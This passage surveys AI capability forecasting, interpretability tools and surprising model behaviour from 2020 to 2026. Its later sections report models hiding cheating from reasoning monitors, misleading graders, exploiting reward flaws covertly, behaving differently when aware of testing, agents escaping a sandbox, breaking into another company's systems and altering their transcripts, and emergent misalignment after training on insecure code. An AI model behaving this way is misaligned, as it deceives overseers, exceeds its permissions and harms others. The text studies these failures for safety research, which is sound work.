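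Later models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, but how hard a task is for people still only roughly predicts where they fail. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew only how long each task takes a person could have forecast GPT-5's overall success rate but not which tasks it would fail.

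Zhou also co-wrote *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes that developers put predictability before performance. Since nobody can verify a general-purpose system for every possible use, the paper suggests training a second, usually simpler model to estimate whether the first will handle a given request well. The user can then send doubtful requests elsewhere. Suppose a bank's network gets 100 of every 1,000 loan decisions wrong. If the second model flags 200 applications for human review and they include 80 of the mistakes, the network makes 20 mistakes in the remaining 800 decisions. Its error rate on those decisions is 2.5 percent, down from 10 percent overall, although nobody has improved the network or explained how it works.

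In 2025 Zhou and other colleagues published a more general version. They rated about 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge each one demands, and used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. For models such as GPT-4o, the predictions were correct about 88 percent of the time, including on unfamiliar kinds of task. That is promising, but always predicting success also gives high accuracy when a model rarely fails, and the model's serious mistakes may be among the 12 percent of cases predicted wrongly.

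### Forecasts of test scores and task lengths

Forecasts of AI models' test scores have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score by an AI model on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. They expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and about 50 percent by 2025. A Google model reached 50.3 percent in June 2022.

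Tests like MATH soon become too easy to track progress over many years. METR therefore measures how long a task a model can complete, counting the time that a human expert would need. For each model it fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

$P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

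In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found a similar doubling time for the whole period, but shorter ones of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These differences greatly change forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. A year later, the best horizon would be about 19 hours on the long trend, 37 hours on the trend since 2023, or 90 hours on the trend since 2024.

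Some forecasts made in 2025 turned out too high. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of progress towards superhuman AI that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published that April, forecast that models would score 85 percent by August on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score that month was about 75 percent. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons would reach eight hours by then. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes.

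The next forecast, unlike the one before it, was too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra raised it to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

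Nobody can use the original test to check that new guess. The estimate for Opus 4.6 could have been anything from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Even the past figures are uncertain. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift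 the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated task lengths from models' scores without new human timings and also found steady doubling, about every six months.

The trend is therefore better established than any single point on it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole record. It found that new versions of tests did not always keep the old scale and that testing methods changed. It also found that many results came from the same few sources, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

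### Test results and real work

An accurate forecast of a test score may still poorly predict what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff used AI. The projections implied that in September 2026 the best models could complete tasks of 26.7 hours with 80 percent reliability. That was 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI.

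The size of this gap depends on several choices. The projections convert a general index of ability into hours, far beyond the range where METR trusts its measurements. Staff may also give AI some tasks that nobody could complete, and they probably assign harder ones as the models improve. Naam's choice of 80 percent reliability matters too. In the same OpenAI data, models completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the horizon at 50 percent reliability is much longer than 12 minutes. But even two to four hours is far below the trend on tests.

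METR's own results point to one reason for the gap. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can check, but models were weaker on tasks where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

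Trends can also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that AI abilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the change. Mowshowitz judged that progress was several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, which had seemed too fast a year earlier.

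nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offered a different explanation. OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later for the same reason. If so, the acceleration was a single step and need not continue. The two explanations fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts for 2027.

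### What falling loss predicted in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that companies use loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026).

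These losses were measured on OpenAI's own computer code, so they are not comparable with those in the 2020 formula. In terms of the chocolate example, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47. Nobody could tell from those percentages alone that models would become able to do research mathematics at 47 percent rather than 42 or 60. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, which predicts that they will be important but not what they will be.

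In the same data, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the later model could do far more. Most of that progress came from training after the model had learned to predict text. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of the text-prediction stage but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

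Even loss became harder to forecast over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A scaling law can be used to forecast loss for a given method, amount of data and amount of computing power, but not when a company will find a better method or buy more computers.

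gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to train larger models, in which case the pace should slow once it has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Broader indexes of ability showed no matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

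Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits for loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. They could do this without forecasting particular abilities. But if they limited only loss, models could still improve in other ways. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models and found that, at a constant loss, abilities still rose about half as fast as they did among the best of these models. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on loss alone could at most halve the pace of progress.

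### Forecasting conduct

Nearly all these forecasts are about what a model can do when someone tests it. They are little help in predicting how it will behave when people use it, such as whether it will lie or delete a file without asking. Nobody can tell from a longer time horizon how often a model will cheat to finish a task, so METR's staff have to check the test runs for cheating afterward.

Researchers have found a few trends in how larger models behave. Ganguli and colleagues found that the rudeness of models' text rose smoothly with model size. In one of the contest tasks, models had to repeat sentences and ignore any instructions in them. Models at first got better at this as they grew, but beyond a certain size they got worse and began to obey the instructions. Anyone extrapolating from the early trend would have wrongly expected larger models to resist this kind of manipulation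 better.

Developers can also change trends in conduct more easily. Training a chatbot to be polite can remove most of its rudeness, and rewarding pleasing answers can make it flatter people. Size and computing power do not determine which behavior a company rewards, so a forecaster would have to predict the company's choice and what the model will learn from it. What models learn from rewards has repeatedly surprised the companies that train them.

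Rare behaviour is a further problem, because a model may have millions of users. If it does something dangerous once in a million requests, a developer who tests 10,000 requests has a 99 percent chance of never seeing it. With 100 million requests a day, it will happen about 100 times daily. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to estimate such risks before release. For each test request, they calculated how likely the model was to give a harmful answer, even if it had not given one. They then used the highest probabilities to estimate what the maximum would be in a much larger set of requests.

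Researchers could forecast several kinds of harmful behaviour for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This method is the closest thing to a scaling law for behaviour, but it applies to a model that already exists. It assumes that users will make requests like the testers' requests. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which developers can no longer take for granted.

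## Attempts to explain how models work, 2020 to 2026

If developers understood what a model was computing, they would have less need to assume that it behaves the same way in use as in tests. They can already read the model's weights and print its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it works on a particular input, but nobody knows what most of these numbers stand for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey with co-authors from more than a dozen institutions, describes the problems researchers would have to solve to find out.

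### Why single neurons are hard to read

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the pictures that most strongly activated individual neurons in an early version of Inception, an image-recognition network. Some neurons were easy to understand. One responded to cars, and its strongest connections came from neurons that detected windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. But another responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who knows only that this neuron is active can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

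Language models turned out to be harder to explain. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), describes the vast majority of neurons in these models as "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts".

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, explains how this mixing can arise. A network with only two neurons can represent five concepts by using a different combination of the two activations for each. On a graph with one activation on each axis, each concept is a direction, and five evenly spaced directions are 72 degrees apart. A later neuron checks for a concept by measuring how far the activations point in that concept's direction.

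If one concept is present at strength 1, its own reading is 1. The readings are cos 72°, or 0.31, for its two neighbours and cos 144°, or −0.81, for the other two. If later neurons subtract 0.31 from each reading and treat anything below zero as zero, they detect only the concept that is present. The scheme fails if two concepts that are not neighbours are present together. Each of their readings falls to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading for the absent concept between them rises to 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The network then detects the absent concept and misses the two that are present.

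This arrangement, known as superposition, therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. Most concepts meet this condition. For example, few sentences mention both Hebrew grammar and steamboat boilers. A model with thousands of neurons can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, but each neuron then helps represent many of them. In the small example, the first neuron helps represent all five concepts.

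### Splitting activity into features

If concepts are directions, researchers can try to recover the directions. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns from the activations of the model under study. It rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a much longer list $f$, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

$$f=\max(0,\,Wh+b),\qquad \hat h=Df+c$$

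Here $\hat h$ is the rebuilt list, and training adjusts the numbers in $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to make the following total as small as possible:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second adds a penalty, set by $\lambda$, for every entry of $f$ above zero, so the solution with the lowest total describes each list of activations with a few entries and leaves the rest at zero. Researchers call the entries features. To find out what a feature stands for, they read the passages in which it is most active and suggest a label, or have another AI model do so.

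Anthropic first used an autoencoder to split 512 neurons in a tiny language model into about 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. In May 2024 it did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features, but about two-thirds of them never became active. Amodei mentions a feature for hesitation, literal or figurative, and another for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case the researchers had found roughly 1 percent of them.

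A feature's label is a guess, so researchers test it by changing the feature's activity. When Anthropic greatly increased the activity of a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence for the label than a set of passages that activate the feature and fit the label, because changing the feature affected the model's behaviour in the way the label suggested.

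The copies are poor, however. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that if a copy from one of the best autoencoders replaces the real activations at a single point in a model, the model predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Someone who understood every feature would therefore still understand only a much weaker model than the one in use.

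In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, the kind of test that had discredited some saliency maps for image networks. Automatic labelling scored the resulting features about as highly as features from trained models, so a high score is weak evidence that the features reflect anything the model has learned.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that they are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But when researchers already know which concept they are looking for, simpler tools do better. One of these is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. A bank that wants to know whether its network represents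 applicants' ages could fit a probe using a few thousand applicants of known age, without finding out what else the network represents.

### Tracing how a model adds two numbers

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for showing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show.

Researchers first build a stand-in for the model by replacing the neurons in each layer with features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the layer's output. They run one prompt through the stand-in and add corrections wherever its numbers differ from the real model's. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is roughly its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. They discard the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph from the prompt to the answer.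 Finally, they alter features inside the real model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with a "capital" feature to produce "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

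Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced a sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem 36 + 59, which it answered correctly. As it processed the two numbers, some features registered their approximate sizes and others their last digits. The calculation then split into two paths that ran side by side:

1. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activated a feature for a sum near 92.
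2. On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
3. The two results together activated features for 95.

The rough path's estimate can be a few units off and still lead to the right answer. An estimate of 92 is enough to identify 95 once the last digit is known, because 95 is the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 also became active when the model was completing the year in a reference to a scientific journal, apparently because the year follows from adding the volume number to the journal's starting date. Because nobody had asked the model for a sum, this makes it more likely that the feature is a real working part of the model.

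The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the trace showed no carrying. The model had learned from human-written text how to explain sums, and had separately learned a way of doing them that made its predictions accurate. There is no sign that it was trying to mislead anyone.

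The trace is also an approximation. Without corrections, the stand-in gave the same answer as the real model only about half the time. The method did not explain why the model drew on some earlier words and not others at each step, though Anthropic published a partial remedy that July. Another Anthropic paper that month described a toy case in which a stand-in produced the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for even a short prompt.

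### Turning activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that produces explanations anyone can read. It uses two copies of the model being studied. The first receives a list of activations from a single point in a text and describes it in less than 500 tokens. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what the activations really encode, so researchers can't grade the description directly and use the quality of the reconstruction instead.

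The researchers measure that quality as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the description is no more use than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true or even to be in plain language. The two copies could have developed a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

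Researchers also edited text descriptions of a model's activations to see whether this could change its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The tool's description of the activations at the end of that line included a plan to end the next one with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, turned both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then often ended its line with "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines were nonsense.

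Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its staff used the tool to investigate an odd response to a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model ran a calculation program that the testers had rigged to return 492, then reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the program and had gone back to that answer. Words connected with deception appeared only when it gave the answer, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Circuit tracing confirmed the account of the arithmetic by showing that an "ends in 91" feature was active from the start and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the program's result.

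The tool often gets details wrong. Given a passage about Korean royal history, it produced a false claim that the passage named a particular source. Its claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes or recurred across neighbouring words. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it. They had nothing to check a claim against when it said that the model suspected a trick.

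Researchers checked the tool indirectly, using a model's awareness that it is being tested. If the tool detects this awareness, it should report it more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when a test is rewritten to look realistic. Both predictions held, although some of the differences were small. The tool reported such awareness in 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten tests, the model never wrote that it thought it was being tested. On another test, about blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the tool had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

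### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Reading what a model writes is much easier than interpreting its internal computations. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. If the chain of thought accurately described how a model reached its answer, companies could easily explain almost every decision it made.

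In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint that pointed to a particular answer. In one kind, the user remarked that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. In another, a message said that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, then gave the answer. The researchers selected cases where a model chose the hinted answer only when it had seen the hint, and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint.

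Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint 25 percent of the time, and the reasoning of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 percent of the time. With the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Brevity does not explain the omissions, since Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it left out the hint and 1,439 when it mentioned it.

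In another experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned using the hint in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. A reader would instead have found a plausible argument for the wrong answer.

These results are limited because the hints were easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a message without writing out any reasoning. Later in 2025, METR and, separately, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models with hints that took some working out, and the models nearly always did that work in writing. This evidence suggests that written reasoning is a poor record of small influences on a model's answer, but a fairly good way to catch a model doing something complicated.

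An experiment at OpenAI supports this view but also shows how easily the method can fail. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model for writing about cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it, and the monitor missed most of the cheating.

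Newer models can also solve more problems without written reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the reassurance from the 2025 tests, because models may no longer need to write out their steps on tasks that once required it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could become less effective as AI develops.

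Translating a model's activations into text has revealed reasoning that the model did not write down. Testers told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, shortcuts for automating a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading whoever was grading the work.

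### Amodei's deadline

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, a few weeks after the first circuit traces. He argued that many of the risks of AI come from not being able to see inside it. For example, developers worry that a model might learn to deceive people, but they can't settle the question by asking it, because a deceptive model could lie. Since they can't observe deceptive reasoning inside a model, they can neither rule out the danger nor prove it to sceptics. He made a similar point about misuse. Developers can discover a trick that gets past a model's safeguards only by trying it, but if they could see inside the model well enough, they might block all such tricks systematically.

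Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. He thought they would be central to the economy and national security, and considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He wanted a kind of brain scan that would find most of a model's faults before release, including any tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

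This was more ambitious than his own forecast. He would bet strongly on reliable scans within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but he worried that powerful AI would come first. To gain time, he asked companies to put more people on the problem. He also wanted governments to limit exports of advanced chips to China, so that democracies might have a lead of a year or two and could use part of it for safety.

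One difficulty with Amodei's case is that he calls AI progress unstoppable while running a company that contributes to it. If it is unacceptable not to understand how central systems work, a company could also wait to build them until it does. In the essay, Amodei discusses how to speed up the research and slow China down, but he does not propose that Anthropic wait.

### Two teams change their aims

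The first big change of direction came at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, its interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team would now choose problems that matter for safety and check its progress on tasks with measurable results.

Nanda explained the decision with a case from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers recorded its activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts from an apparently real user, and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction for "I am being tested". They then removed some of that direction while the model worked:

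$$h' = h-\alpha\,(h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{real}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much they removed. With its awareness of the test suppressed, the model misbehaved in up to 8 percent of cases. The sum is simple enough for a school pupil, and years of work on taking models apart had contributed nothing to it. Nanda drew the lesson that researchers should start with a problem and use whatever tool solves it. His team gives open-ended exploration about two weeks before asking whether the findings help with a task that someone can score.

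Such tasks can mislead. A method that stops today's models from recognising tests may fail on a later model that represents the idea of a test differently, and researchers could not tell this from the method's score on the old task. They hoped to avoid this problem by reverse-engineering models to find out what they do in general.

Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully, by splitting their mechanisms into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it continues some basic research. It changed focus partly because models' written reasoning was becoming less informative. Claude and other AI systems had also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover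 up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

Both teams judged that they would do more good with other work in the time available. This judgement was as much about deadlines as about neural networks, and neither team proved that a full explanation is impossible. Their decisions still count against the hope in Amodei's essay, because the researchers closest to the problem no longer expect to understand whole models before those models become very powerful.

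### What companies use the tools for

Developers now use these methods to investigate strange behaviour and to monitor models as they run. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translated activations showed that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led Anthropic's staff to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Without this clue, they would have had to guess what to look for in an enormous amount of training data.

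Companies need cheaper methods for routine monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on activations as the lowest of several layers of monitoring, followed by AI reviewers, automated investigations and people. Anthropic has been working on the Jacobian lens, a quicker way to read out concepts that needs only one fixed calculation at each layer of the model. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version that discards some of the noise. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already monitors its models in use with systems based on tools that translate activity into text, but these are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

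The natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to explain in full, and agents often produce much longer ones.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would catch 99 dangerous actions and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in a thousand would be real. Staff could not stop work for each one, but they can pass the alarms to a slower, more accurate check, so companies arrange monitors in layers. The first layer would still miss one dangerous action a day, and nobody knows the real error rates, because researchers can't check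 the monitor's most important results.

A serious incident in July 2026 showed how much investigations still depended on what models write. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. James Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their evidence was mainly a message board and some 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability". The investigators could no longer question the main model. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of those it evaluated.

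Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. That is partly fair, since investigators can't use a tool on a model they don't have. But he also quotes the Google DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long agent tasks in complicated surroundings. If so, access to the model would have helped less than his title suggests.

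### Is a partial explanation enough?

Researchers have fully explained some very small networks. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues took apart one that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. It had learned to treat each number as an angle, $wa$ or $wb$, and to combine the two with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A full turn of the circle corresponds to 113, so the remainder comes out automatically. Nobody had programmed this method, and the researchers showed that the network relied on it. Trained networks are therefore not necessarily inexplicable, contrary to Yampolskiy's more sweeping arguments.

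This success has not carried over to large models, partly because of their size and partly because a language model has to store millions of facts and exceptions that follow from no formula. A complete explanation might be as long as the weights and no easier to understand. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training models with nearly all their weights set to zero. The mechanisms for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, were then small enough to draw. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so no company is likely to build its main product this way.

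Supporters of partial explanation reply that safety doesn't require a complete account. A doctor can detect diabetes with a blood test without explaining everything in the patient's body. The best evidence for this view comes from tests in which researchers secretly give a model a fault and ask others to find it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. In a 2025 contest, three of four teams found the fault, and the team that failed could only talk to the model. In 2026, AI investigators using a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any of the training data, but investigators using sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably.

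A partial explanation of a model can reveal some faults, but a safety guarantee would require showing that no serious fault remains. If a probe for deception detects nothing, the model may be honest, or it may represent this kind of deception in a way the probe doesn't measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model might hold information it cannot express in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, and that their tool might miss it. A bank could therefore use these tools to find out that its network penalises people who have moved house, but not to prove that the network will behave sensibly in a recession.

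Companies can also make these tools less reliable by using them in training. If a company retrains a model each time a monitor flags a problem, it may fix the problem, or it may remove only the signs that the monitor can detect, as happened with written reasoning at OpenAI. Keeping some tools out of training would reduce this risk, but a company about to release a product has a reason to use every signal it has.

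Most of the published successes so far involve faults that researchers planted or had already noticed in a model's behaviour. A more informative measure would be how many serious faults the tools find before anyone notices them in other ways, and how many they miss that turn up later, but no company has published either figure.

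## Model behaviour that surprised developers, and their responses, 2023 to 2026

Interpretability tools found few of the publicly known serious faults in AI models. Users, journalists and outside researchers noticed most of them, or staff came across them in old records, sometimes months later.

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of people on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, and Microsoft expected people to use it for things like planning a holiday. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or insisted that the year was 2022. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

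Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it tended to copy the user's tone. But Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had confessed its love, and that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". This is hard to accept, because anyone at Microsoft could have talked to the chatbot for two hours before the launch. The previous November, a user of a trial version had also complained on the company's support forum that the chatbot was rude. On 17 February Microsoft limited each session to five questions, which mostly stopped the outbursts, although nobody had fully explained them.

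### Training on insecure code

Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in February 2025, was much harder to foresee. They gave GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, extra training on 6,000 short exchanges. In each, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

The researchers' model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When they asked for its philosophical thoughts on humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave people. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested a large dose of sleeping pills.

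The researchers measured the effect by asking the model eight open-ended questions many times. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers counted scores below 30 as misaligned and left out incoherent answers. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers had picked the eight questions partly because the answers were striking, so they also tested the model on a larger set of questions fixed in advance, where the rate was about 6 percent.

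They trained other models for comparison:

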